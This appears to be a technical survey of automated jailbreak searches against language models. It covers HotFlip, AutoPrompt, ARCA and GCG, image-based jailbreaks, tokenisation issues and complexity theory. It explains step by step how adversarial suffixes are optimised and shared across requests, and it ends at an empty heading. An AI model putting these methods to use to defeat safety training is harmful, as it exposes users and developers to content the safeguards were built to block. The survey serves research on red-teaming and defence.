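A search program works on tokens, but most attackers can send only text. They have to convert the tokens they find into text, which the model's tokeniser then splits into tokens again, not always in the same places. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) gives the example of a search that finds the tokens "abc" and "def", when OpenAI's tokeniser always splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". The model then receives two tokens that the search did not choose, and the loss may be quite different from the one the search calculated.

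This happens because many token sequences can spell the same text. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) gives the example of "revolution", which might be one token or the sequence "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, but a standard tokeniser produces only one of them, so some of the 10⁹⁰ suffixes cannot reach the model through a chat window.

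A program can avoid the problem by converting each candidate to text and back to tokens, then discarding it if the tokens change. It has to check the whole conversation, because the last characters of the request may merge with the first characters of the suffix, and the end of the suffix may merge with the marker that follows it. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) reports that earlier programs checked only the suffix. In 3,000 runs of GCG, which produced 750,000 candidates, checking the whole conversation caught 2% more unreachable sequences and affected 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks were unreachable.

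The effect on success rates is less clear. *AdversariaLLM* attributes improvements of up to 28% on some models to its corrections, but these also fixed errors in spacing and end-of-turn markers. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* retokenised every candidate before scoring it and reports no noticeable effect on its success rate. Retokenisation can ruin individual results, but a careful programmer can deal with it, so it probably explains little of the gap between searched and hand-written prompts in 2023.

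### What happens with images

Models that accept images show what happens when the attacker's input is almost continuous. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings, and the language model processes them along with the text. A program can therefore compute a gradient back to the pixels.

Carlini and colleagues used this to attack four set-ups built on open models: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. As in their text experiments, they tried to make the model begin its reply with a particular toxic phrase. Each search started from an image of random pixels and ran for at most 500 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes a step along the gradient and then moves any value outside the permitted range back into it. Every search succeeded on all four set-ups, whatever conversation came before, while existing text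 searches mostly failed on the chat model Vicuna.

This shows that safety training had not removed the harmful behaviour and that an ordinary optimiser could bring it out when given a suitable input. But images and suffixes differ in both the number of possible inputs and how easy they are to search, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered more.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, made a closer comparison on MiniGPT-4. An image takes up 32 token positions in that model, so they compared searching for an image with searching for a 32-token text. All the searches ran for 5,000 steps and used the same loss, which was low when the model was likely to produce any of 66 derogatory sentences. The text search used AutoPrompt's algorithm and needed about 12 times as much computation, but it ended with a higher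 loss than any of the image searches.

The researchers then tested the results on 40 harmful requests in four categories, sampled ten replies to each request and judged them by hand. The table gives the percentage of replies that were harmful. One of the image searches could change each colour value by at most 16 of its 256 levels.

| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
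|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image, no search | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Searched text | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |
| Searched image, small changes only | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Searched image, no limit | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |

The unrestricted image produced more harmful replies than the searched text in every category. The restricted image did so in three categories but did worse than the text on disinformation. On requests about violence and crime, the searched text produced fewer harmful replies than an ordinary image. The searched images still worked well in this category, although none of the searches had targeted it.

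Even with changes limited to 16 levels in either direction, each of the image's 150,528 colour values can take up to 33 values, which gives about 760,000 bits in total, compared with fewer than 500 for the text. This comparison therefore doesn't separate the two claims about discrete tokens either. Qi and colleagues were cautious about it and noted that better token search methods might narrow the gap.

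Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, came closer to separating them by measuring how much control each bit of input gives the attacker. In the main comparison, the attacks tried to make a very small model, with 70 million parameters and no safety training, continue a random text with particular random tokens. An attack that could change only input tokens needed about eight of them to control one output token. An attack that could set the input vectors freely could control about 24 output tokens with the vector at a single position. But a free vector contains far more bits than a token. After adjusting for this, Fort found that the two attacks were about equally strong, within a factor of two.

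In this experiment, tokens gave the attacker less control mostly because they carried less information. However, the search tried all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary at each position and kept the best one before moving to the next, which is practical only for a tiny model. On a large chat model, where a program can test only a small fraction of the candidates, the difficulty of the search is likely to matter more. Jailbreaks are also an easier goal than random continuations, because a compliant opening is a natural reply to which the model already assigns some probability.

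### What complexity theory proves

Researchers have since proved formal versions of the claim that the search is computationally hard.

The most relevant result is in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They consider a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with fixed weights, a set of questions with desired answers, and a limit on the loss. The problem is to decide whether any prompt up to a certain length brings the loss below the limit. Their loss is almost the same as the token-forcing loss, except that it covers the whole answer and the prompt comes before the question.

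Yu and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, even with only one question and one answer. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem. The same holds when the model always picks the most likely token and the attacker wants an exact answer.

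The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the goal is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. For any 3-SAT puzzle, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task such that a good enough prompt exists only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method that always found good prompts would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as is widely believed, this rules out a fast method that works for every possible transformer. It does not show that the search is hard for any particular chat model. The transformers in the proof have weights designed to encode a puzzle, while a chat model gets its weights from training on text. Many NP-complete problems are also manageable in practice, and engineers routinely solve large logic puzzles of this kind when they check chip designs. The theory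 also describes how the work grows as the problem gets bigger, not whether a problem of a given size can be solved. If the suffix always has 20 tokens, the number of suffixes grows only as the 20th power of the vocabulary size, so trying them all counts as efficient in this theory, even though testing 10⁹⁰ suffixes is impossible.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can give every possible combination of answers, within a given loss, in response to prompts of limited length. Freely chosen vectors, however, can make a suitable transformer reproduce any finite set of answers. This confirms that discrete prompts are less powerful in general. But an attacker needs only a compliant reply to a particular request, and the theorem does not rule that out.

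Neither result shows that the search is hard because tokens are discrete, since Yu and colleagues do not prove that the continuous version is easier to search. *MEMSAD* (2026) does compare the two, but for an attack that plants text in an AI agent's memory. The attacker wants the agent to retrieve the text without setting off a detector, and wants to change as few tokens as possible. Finding the best changes is NP-hard for networks built from linear pieces. The proof uses the closest vector problem, which is to find the point on a regular grid nearest to a given point. If the attacker can choose any vectors instead of tokens, a computer can solve the attacker's problem efficiently within any one region where the network follows a single linear formula.

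In that setting, the problem is hard because the input has to be made of tokens. But a large network can have an enormous number of linear regions, and solving the problem in one region does not solve it in all of them. The result also does not apply directly to chat models, which are not built entirely from linear pieces.

Token searches can still work well in practice despite these theorems, because an attacker needs only one good suffix for one trained model rather than a method that always works. In September 2023, two months after GCG appeared, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* described the discreteness of text as "only a temporary roadblock".

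## AutoPrompt and its relatives, and why they failed on chat models

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried two search algorithms on chat models. These algorithms came from earlier work on fooling text classifiers and measuring the knowledge stored in language models. The stronger one, ARCA, belongs to a family that chooses token swaps using the gradient forecasts described in the previous section.

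### HotFlip and the cheap forecast

In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues set out to fool a classifier that sorted news articles into four topics. The classifier read text one character at a time, so the basic move, or flip, was to replace one character with another. An attacker could test every flip, but a 1,000-character article and a 70-character alphabet would require 69,000 runs of the model. HotFlip needs one run forwards and one backwards, which together give a derivative for every character of the alphabet at every position. The forecast for replacing character a with character b is then a subtraction:

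estimated change in loss = derivative for b − derivative for a

If the derivatives at the last letter of "good" are 0.2 for "d" and 0.9 for "p", changing the word to "goop" should raise the loss by about 0.7. The attacker wants a higher loss here because it means the classifier gives the correct topic less probability.

To combine several flips, the program used beam search, keeping the ten best altered texts at each step. It could change at most 10% of an article's characters. On more than 90% of the articles, it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence.

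Swapping whole words worked much less well. To preserve the meaning of the film reviews, the researchers allowed a swap only if the new word had a similar embedding and was the same part of speech. One or two swaps fooled the classifier on 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The low figure is at least partly due to these rules, which don't apply to jailbreaks because an adversarial suffix need not mean anything.

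HotFlip chose flips by their predicted effects, without running the model to check each one. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 algorithms on four open chat models in 2026, HotFlip came last by a clear margin.

### One trigger for many inputs

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, left the original text unchanged and added a short run of tokens, called a trigger. They searched for a trigger that would work with any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, so that a swap scored well only if it seemed likely to help across the batch.

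They also checked the forecasts by running the model. At each position, the program tried each of the tokens with the best forecasts, typically 20, and kept the sequences with the lowest true loss. Wallace and colleagues found that testing several candidates this way greatly improved the results.

Adding a trigger to positive film reviews reduced one classifier's accuracy from 86.2% to 46% with one word, 29.1% with three and 13% with ten. Another model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. When it did follow, the model was right 89.5% of the time, but adding a single common word cut this to 0.03%. That word was strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, and the model had learned to use it as a shortcut. An attack on a classifier can therefore succeed because of a quirk in its dataset.

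The closest of these experiments to a jailbreak used GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. The researchers searched for a trigger that made a collection of racist texts more likely, rather than one exact continuation, because a good language model continues whatever the user has written. Thirty short handwritten statements were enough. With a six-token trigger, the smallest GPT-2 produced explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger worked 58% of the time on a version about three times as large, which the search had not used. But GPT-2 had no safety training, so the search did not have to overcome a tendency to refuse.

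### AutoPrompt step by step

*AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) put the next version of the algorithm to a constructive use, measuring what masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa had learned from ordinary text. These models fill in a blank in a passage. To test whether BERT can judge film reviews, a researcher might add "this movie was" and a blank to each review, then compare the probabilities of "fantastic" and "terrible". If BERT does badly, however, the wording of the prompt may be at fault.

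AutoPrompt searches for better wording. Each prompt consists of the review, a few trigger tokens and the blank, and the same trigger tokens serve for every review. The search tries to raise the log-probability that the model fills the blank with a word for the correct label. One step works like this:

1. Pick one trigger position and leave the others as they are.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards on a batch of labelled reviews to get the gradient at that position.
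3. Score every token in the vocabulary by multiplying its embedding by the gradient.
4. Keep the k tokens with the highest scores.
5. Put each of these k tokens into the prompt in turn, run the model on a second batch, and keep the best.

As a formula, the score in step 3 is

score(w) = embedding of w · gradient of log p(correct label)

This is the forecast from the previous section without the parts that are the same for every candidate. Higher scores are better because AutoPrompt raises a log-probability instead of lowering a loss.

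Suppose the current token at the chosen position is "the", the average log-probability of the correct label is −1.20, and the gradient is (0.1, −0.2). The vocabulary has five tokens and k is 3.

| Token | Embedding | Score | True log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| overall | (3, −1) | 0.5 | −1.45 |
| mood | (1, −1) | 0.3 | −0.95 |
| film | (2, 0) | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| the (current) | (0, 1) | −0.2 | −1.20 |
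| green | (−1, 2) | −0.5 | not tested |

The program tests "overall", "mood" and "film". The token with the highest score makes the prompt worse in the step 5 test, so the program keeps "mood" instead. It then repeats the process, possibly at another position. After each round it measures the prompt on examples set aside for this purpose, and at the end it returns the prompt that performed best on them.

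Scoring the whole vocabulary takes about as much compute as one ordinary forward and backward pass, and testing the k shortlisted tokens adds k more forward passes. Shin and colleagues set k to 10 or 100 in their film-review experiments. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the search therefore tests at most one token in 300 and relies on the gradient to shortlist a good one.

### Where searched prompts beat hand-written ones

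On SST-2, a standard set of film reviews, BERT classified 82.3% correctly with AutoPrompt's prompt and 63.2% with one the researchers wrote by hand. RoBERTa, a stronger model, scored 91.4% and 85.2%. On LAMA, a benchmark of facts such as people's birthplaces, BERT's first answer was right 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt, 31.1% with hand-written prompts, and 34.1% with the best earlier single prompts, which came from text mining and paraphrasing. So in 2020, searching over discrete tokens could already produce better prompts than people did, at least on these tasks.

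The film-review comparison favoured AutoPrompt. It used thousands of labelled reviews and two days of tuning on eight graphics cards, and was compared with a single hand-written template. AutoPrompt also selected the words that counted as positive or negative, with up to five per label, while the hand-written prompt had one per label. Going from one word to three raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, so part of AutoPrompt's lead probably came from these words rather than the searched tokens.

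Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that AutoPrompt's lead on facts came partly from learning the answers in the examples used in the search. For one relation, the position a person held, its prompt made BERT answer "bishop" every time. Zhong and colleagues split the facts into easy ones, which simple models could guess from the training examples, and hard ones, which those models could not. On the easy facts, AutoPrompt scored 68.2% and hand-written prompts 41.5%, but on the hard ones the scores were 26.7% and 24.3%. For relations that pair each subject with one object, such as countries and their capitals, hand-written prompts scored 68% and AutoPrompt 58%.

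This is a serious problem for anyone measuring what BERT knows, but not for an attacker, who needs only the desired output, whether the model "knew" the answer or the prompt led it there. Shin and colleagues also wrote that AutoPrompt is "sometimes brittle" because its search is greedy and the space of phrases is large, and this weakness does matter for attacks.

### What ARCA added

By early 2023, the strongest algorithm of this type was ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent). Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, designed it to find surprising failures, such as French prompts that a model continues in English, before developers release the model. Like AutoPrompt, ARCA changes one token at a time, ranks the tokens in the vocabulary by their predicted effect, and then tests a shortlist.

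For attacks with a fixed target, ARCA differs from AutoPrompt mainly in where it takes the gradient. AutoPrompt takes it at the current token, so its forecast of the loss gets worse as the new token's embedding gets farther away. ARCA puts several random tokens in the position, 32 in the experiments, and averages their gradients. Jones and colleagues suggest that this approximates the loss better over the whole range of embeddings.

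The previous section's example shows how this can help. The loss was (x − 1)² + 4y², and the gradient at the current token (0, 0) ranked the only useful candidate last. Suppose ARCA samples the three candidates. The gradients at those points are (4, 0), (2, 16) and (0, 1.6), which average about (2, 5.9).

| Candidate | Score with the averaged gradient (lower is better) | True loss |
|---|---|---|
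| (1, 0.2) | 3.2 | 0.16 |
| (3, 0) | 6.0 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 15.7 | 17 |

The ranking is now correct, but the average is still a rough guide. It gives the current token a score of 0, better than any of the three, although moving to (1, 0.2) would cut the loss from 1 to 0.16.

ARCA can also search for a prompt and an output together, which helps when the auditor wants a certain type of output rather than exact words. The ordinary gradient for an output token covers its effect on later tokens but leaves out how likely the model is to produce the token itself. The gradient of the model's log-probability is therefore zero for the last output token. ARCA computes the missing term exactly, because a single run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. When Jones and colleagues searched for harmless prompts that led to toxic outputs, ARCA found them reliably and AutoPrompt never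 found one. This correction doesn't help when the output is fixed in advance, as a target prefix is.

Jones and colleagues compared how well ARCA, AutoPrompt and GBDA find prompts that make a model produce a fixed output. GBDA searches over probabilities of tokens instead of the tokens themselves. The models were a 762-million-parameter GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, neither of which had safety training. In one test, the target output was a particular US senator's name. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time and AutoPrompt 58%, while GBDA never got above 5%.

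Toxic phrases of three tokens were harder, and all three algorithms failed more often than they succeeded. Some of these phrases may have been impossible to produce with any prompt of the permitted length, so the researchers also calculated success rates for only the phrases that at least one run had produced. On GPT-2 these rates were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA. Even under easier conditions than a chat window, the best algorithm failed to produce about two in five of the phrases known to be possible.

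### The tests on chat models

Carlini and colleagues made the task more realistic. They took harmless conversations from a public dataset and tried to make the model's next reply contain a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The search could choose up to 30 tokens, placed before or after the user's question. As in real chat software, a fixed marker separated these tokens from the reply.

The researchers tested GPT-2, LLaMA and Vicuna. GPT-2 had neither chat nor safety training, LLaMA had no safety training, and Vicuna was a version of LLaMA that developers had fine-tuned to behave well. An attack counted as successful if the toxic phrase appeared anywhere in the reply.

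| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after it | GBDA, tokens before the question | GBDA, tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

When its tokens were close to the reply, ARCA succeeded on 84% of cases for GPT-2 but only 8% for Vicuna. GPT-2 is older and much smaller, so LLaMA, at 61%, is a fairer comparison with Vicuna. The tokens' position made a large difference on LLaMA but hardly any on Vicuna. The true rates may be slightly lower, because the phrase check also counted a few replies in which the model swore and then took it back.

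Carlini and colleagues did not test HotFlip or the universal-trigger search because, they said, ARCA generalised and outperformed both. They did not test AutoPrompt either, so the evidence that it would have failed is indirect. It comes mainly from Jones and colleagues' tests, in which ARCA outperformed AutoPrompt.

### A test with a known solution

The low success rates for Vicuna could mean either that safety training had made the model robust, so that few or no successful prompts existed, or that the algorithms had missed prompts that would have worked. To find out which was more plausible, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions.

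They began with pieces of text from Wikipedia that nearly always have the same continuation. For example, GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama" after "Barack". But if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", the model is likely to close the bracket instead. The researchers tried either every possible token sequence of a given length or a million random ones in front of each piece of text, and recorded what GPT-2 produced. They then chose the rarest output as the target. At least one sequence had produced it, so the task was possible.

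The search algorithm received the same text and target and had to find a sequence that worked, though not necessarily the known one. Carlini and colleagues used eight sets of cases, varying the length of the target and letting the attacker control 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. They also repeated the tests with extra tokens. With five times as many, for example, the search could use 50 tokens on a case solvable with 10.

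| Tokens the search could use | Cases ARCA solved | Cases GBDA solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed a solution in almost nine out of ten cases. With ten times as many tokens, it had far more possible solutions but still failed in more than two-thirds of cases.

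ARCA probably did better than chance for the number of candidates it tested. Carlini and colleagues set the difficulty so that random guessing would need about a million tries on average. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, ARCA tested 32 candidates at each position in each of up to 50 rounds, or at most 16,000 for a ten-token prompt. That many random guesses would solve only 1.6% of cases. If Carlini and colleagues used similar settings, the gradient helped, but not enough to make up for testing hundreds of thousands fewer candidates than random guessing would need.

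A search this weak cannot show whether a model is robust. If it misses most of the prompts that would work, its failure on Vicuna is weak evidence that such prompts are rare. The failure also does not prove that Vicuna was vulnerable to text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would break it, partly because they had succeeded with images.

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) gives a later example of the same danger. It describes attacks on models trained not to produce the word "purple". As the models received more defensive training, GCG, the successor to these algorithms, had more difficulty and needed longer suffixes, more steps and sometimes a hand-written starting point. Someone who tried only the usual settings might have concluded that the defences worked.

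The test with known solutions also has limits. Carlini and colleagues used only GPT-2, because brute force takes so much compute, and the targets were harmless text. They argued that algorithms which fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to succeed on safety-trained models, which are harder to attack. This is reasonable, but they did not test it. The cases also required an exact and very rare output, with fixed text between the attacker's tokens and the reply. This helps explain why ARCA did so badly on this test but reached 84% on GPT-2 in the toxicity test, where the phrase could appear anywhere in the reply.

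### Why the older algorithms did badly

AutoPrompt's original task was much easier than a jailbreak. AutoPrompt had to change the probability of one word in a blank right after its trigger tokens, several words could count as correct, and nobody had trained BERT to resist. In the chat tests, ARCA had to influence up to three tokens that a fixed marker separated from its own, and Vicuna's training worked against it.

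The searches were also small. At Jones and colleagues' settings, a search for a 30-token prompt tests at most 48,000 candidates. *Faster-GCG* (2024) reports that a standard GCG run tests 256,000, and explains that GCG needs so many because the gradient often ranks candidates wrongly. ARCA's short searches suited its original purpose, since each took less than a minute and an auditor could run thousands.

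The choice of target may have mattered as much. Carlini and colleagues wanted a toxic phrase in the middle of a harmless conversation, where it would be a very unnatural reply. When Zou and colleagues tested AutoPrompt a month later, they made harmful requests and used a target in which the model agreed to help. This may help explain why AutoPrompt scored 95% on Vicuna-7B. The models may also have differed, since the Vicuna link in Carlini and colleagues' paper goes to StableVicuna, a variant trained with RLHF. Both studies searched over discrete tokens, so discreteness alone can't explain the difference in results.

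## Greedy Coordinate Gradient and what it changed

Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in July 2023 and describe it as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. Their one structural difference is that AutoPrompt tests replacements at only one position in each step, while GCG tests them at positions throughout the suffix.

### One step of the algorithm

Testing all 640,000 single-token changes to a 20-token suffix at every step would be too slow, so GCG tests a small sample of them. At the settings that Zou and colleagues used, one step works like this:

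1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient at all 20 positions.
2. At each position, use the gradient to forecast the effect of every token in the vocabulary, and shortlist the 256 tokens with the best forecasts.
3. Make 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 copies and keep the copy with the lowest true loss.

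The shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and the program tests 512 of them, about a tenth, at each step. Over 500 steps it makes 256,000 tests, whereas testing every possible single-token change at each step would take 1,250 times as many. GCG is still slow. According to *HarmBench*, attacking one request on a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. At that speed, one chip would need about five and a half days to attack all 400 of the benchmark's text requests once.

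The random draw in step 3 is as likely to pick the token with the 256th-best forecast as the one with the best. Ignoring the order within the top 256 does less harm than one might expect, because the forecasts often rank candidates wrongly.

In step 4, the program moves to the best of the 512 copies even if its loss is higher than that of the current suffix. This can help it leave some suffixes where a search that accepts only improvements would get stuck. In the earlier example with two positions, such a search stays at AA. If each shortlist contained only the other token, GCG would have to move to AB or BA, although both have a higher loss, and from there it could reach BB, the best suffix. But if a shortlist also contained the current token, a copy could come out unchanged, and the program would stay at AA.

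### Why it helps to test many positions

Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt and GCG the same shortlist of 256 tokens per position and the same 512 tests per step. AutoPrompt draws all its candidates in a step from one position, so it can test at most 256 different suffixes. If both algorithms draw at random, GCG tests about 487 different suffixes per step and AutoPrompt about 221.

AutoPrompt can also pick a position where no shortlisted token helps. Suppose that only 3 of the 20 positions offer an improvement, and that each of their shortlists contains 4 useful tokens. AutoPrompt has a 15% chance of picking one of those positions, and otherwise it wastes the step. GCG draws from a pool in which 12 of the 5,120 swaps are useful, so the probability that it tests at least one of them is

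1 − (1 − 12/5,120)^512 ≈ 0.70

The result depends on how the useful swaps are distributed. If every shortlist contained exactly one, AutoPrompt could find it by testing all 256 tokens at its chosen position. GCG would find at least one useful swap only 87% of the time, but it would often find several and keep the best. Zou and colleagues describe the effect of their change as surprisingly large, but their results do not show how useful swaps are typically distributed.

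### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues tested both algorithms on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B Chat with the two kinds of AdvBench test. The 20 searched tokens were the whole user message in the exact-string test and a suffix after the request in the instruction test. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last two columns are for a single suffix that the search fitted to 25 requests.

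| Model | Algorithm | Exact strings | One suffix per request | Shared suffix, the 25 requests | Shared suffix, 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

On Vicuna, GCG was far better than AutoPrompt at producing exact strings, succeeding 88% of the time against 25%, but hardly better at getting the model to comply with requests. One wrong token makes an exact match fail, so a small difference in per-token accuracy becomes a large difference in success rate. The strings averaged 16 tokens. If each token came out right independently of the others, AutoPrompt's 25% would correspond to about 92% per-token accuracy, and GCG's 88% to about 99%. A compliant reply can take many forms, so AutoPrompt's weaker search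 was good enough for that task.

Twenty input tokens were often enough to control 16 output tokens, a much lower ratio of input to output tokens than the eight to one that Fort measured. But Fort's targets were random tokens, while the targets here were ordinary text, in which earlier words help predict later ones.

AutoPrompt had the same budget, targets and procedure for combining requests as GCG, so its high scores on Vicuna suggest that success there did not depend on GCG's new way of choosing positions. The choice of algorithm mattered much more on Llama 2, which was harder to attack. Zou and colleagues suggest that earlier attacks were also less successful because researchers had mostly tried to fool text classifiers. The challenge there was to fool the classifier without changing the text's meaning, and a string of gibberish would not have shown that this was possible.

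*HarmBench* later compared the two algorithms using the same judge and a wider range of requests. GCG did better on 18 of 19 open models and tied on the other. As in 2023, its lead was larger on Llama 2 7B, where it succeeded on 32.5% of requests against AutoPrompt's 15.3%, than on Vicuna-7B, where it succeeded on 65.5% against 56.3%. The rates are lower than in 2023 partly because a quarter of the requests asked for copyrighted text, and an attack on those counted as a success only if the model reproduced the text.

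They tied on a model that the benchmark's creators had trained to resist GCG. Running a full search for every training example would have taken too long, so training used a pool of 180 attack prompts and ran five GCG steps on a few of them at a time. GCG succeeded on 5.5% of requests to the resulting model and 69.5% of requests to Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training. But two attacks in which a language model wrote the prompts succeeded on 48.0% and 60.8% of requests to the trained model. Training against GCG therefore gave only limited protection against prompts in ordinary language.

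### One suffix for many requests

For a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues used 25 requests, each with its own target prefix. The program adds up the losses, so it can choose a swap that helps with many requests over one that helps greatly with a few. Suppose two requests each have a loss of 5. The program would choose a swap that lowers both losses to 2.5, for a total of 5, over one that lowers one loss to 1 and leaves the other at 5, for a total of 6.

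It also adds up the gradients to make the shortlists, but first it limits each gradient to a length of 1 to keep one request from dominating. If two requests had gradients of (6, 0) and (0, 1), the sum without this limit would be (6, 1), which points almost entirely in the first request's direction. With the limit, the sum is (1, 1).

The program searches with only the first of the 25 requests until it finds a suffix that works, then adds the second and continues until one suffix works for both, and so on. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than using all the requests from the start, probably because a suffix that already works for several requests is a better starting point for the next one than an arbitrary string.

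The same method can search against several models at once. If the models share a tokeniser, each model's gradient gives one forecast per vocabulary token, and the program can add each token's forecasts across models. Suffixes found this way using several open models also worked, to varying degrees, on commercial chatbots.

Some suffixes contained readable fragments, although the search started from an arbitrary string and the loss did not reward readability. One included an instruction to repeat the request after a word of agreement, which is close to a familiar hand-written trick. Zou and colleagues had the impression that readable fragments were more common when they combined several requests and models.

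A universal suffix takes more computation to find, because the program has to test each candidate on every request added so far. With all 25 requests in use, a step takes 512 × 25 = 12,800 tests. The evidence is mixed on whether this is worthwhile. In the 2023 results for Llama 2, the shared suffix succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 56% for suffixes made for individual requests. *HarmBench* found the reverse on the same model, with 21.2% for the shared suffix and 32.5% for individual ones.

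Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, compared searching for one suffix using ten requests together with running ten separate searches on one request each, using the same total computation. They repeated the comparison three times on each of three small models. On Google's Gemma 2, none of the separately found suffixes was more universal than the shared one. At least one was more universal in two of the three trials on Llama 3.1 and in all three on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. An attacker can therefore sometimes get a universal suffix from single-request searches, but has to test the suffixes to identify it.

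### What a suffix does inside the model

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied why some suffixes generalise. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for the smallest Gemma 2 model, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers then traced how information from the suffix reached the reply. In a transformer, information passes from one position to another only through attention. At each layer, every position takes in a weighted sum of vectors from itself and the positions before it. A researcher can block a particular route by setting its attention weights to zero.

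Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for 1,000 successful jailbreaks. When they blocked the route from the suffix to the chat markers just before the model's reply, almost every jailbreak failed. Blocking other routes from the suffix made the attack fail only occasionally. They also took prompts that had failed and replaced the attention output at these markers with the output from a successful attack on the same request. In most cases, the model then complied.

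The suffix must do more than make the model choose "Sure" as its first word at the markers, even though the search optimised only the opening of the reply. When the researchers started the reply with agreement themselves, blocking the route still made most of the attacks fail. With the reply already begun this way, adding a GCG suffix also produced more harmful answers than adding a meaningless string.

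To measure how strongly the suffix influenced the last marker, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated a dominance score at each layer:

dominance = (contribution of the suffix · total attention output) / (length of the total)²

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 3) and the request contributes (1, 0), for a total of (4, 3). The squared length of the total is 25. The suffix's dominance is (3 × 4 + 3 × 3)/25 = 0.84, and the request's is 4/25 = 0.16. The dominance scores of all the parts of a prompt add up to 1.

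GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other text in the same place, including a hand-written instruction to cooperate. In successful attacks, the harmful request contributed very little to the last marker, especially in the later layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. The model can still answer because each token of the reply can attend directly to the request.

More universal suffixes tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation at the most informative layer was 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. This correlation is moderate, so many other factors must matter, but experiments that changed the attention support a causal role. Searches that also rewarded this kind of attention found more universal suffixes on all three models. Weakening the strongest 1% of connections from the user's message to the markers reduced the success rate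 of a set of GCG prompts from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and lowered the models' scores on two tests of general ability by at most about two percentage points. But most of the detailed analysis used one small model, and all of it concerned GCG.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) looks at what happens to the model's internal state as a whole. It uses the *refusal direction*, which is the average internal state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier research found that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

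Researchers made 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four open models and tried them on requests that the search had not used. The best predictor of success was usually how far the suffix pushed the model's internal state away from the refusal direction. A one-standard-deviation increase in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

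The two explanations fit together, because if little information from the harmful request reaches the last marker, the internal state there should look less like the one a harmful prompt normally produces. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest this connection but leave the details to future work. The push predicts success well, but when Ball and colleagues added it to GCG's loss, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose only from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting.

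### Larger and newer models

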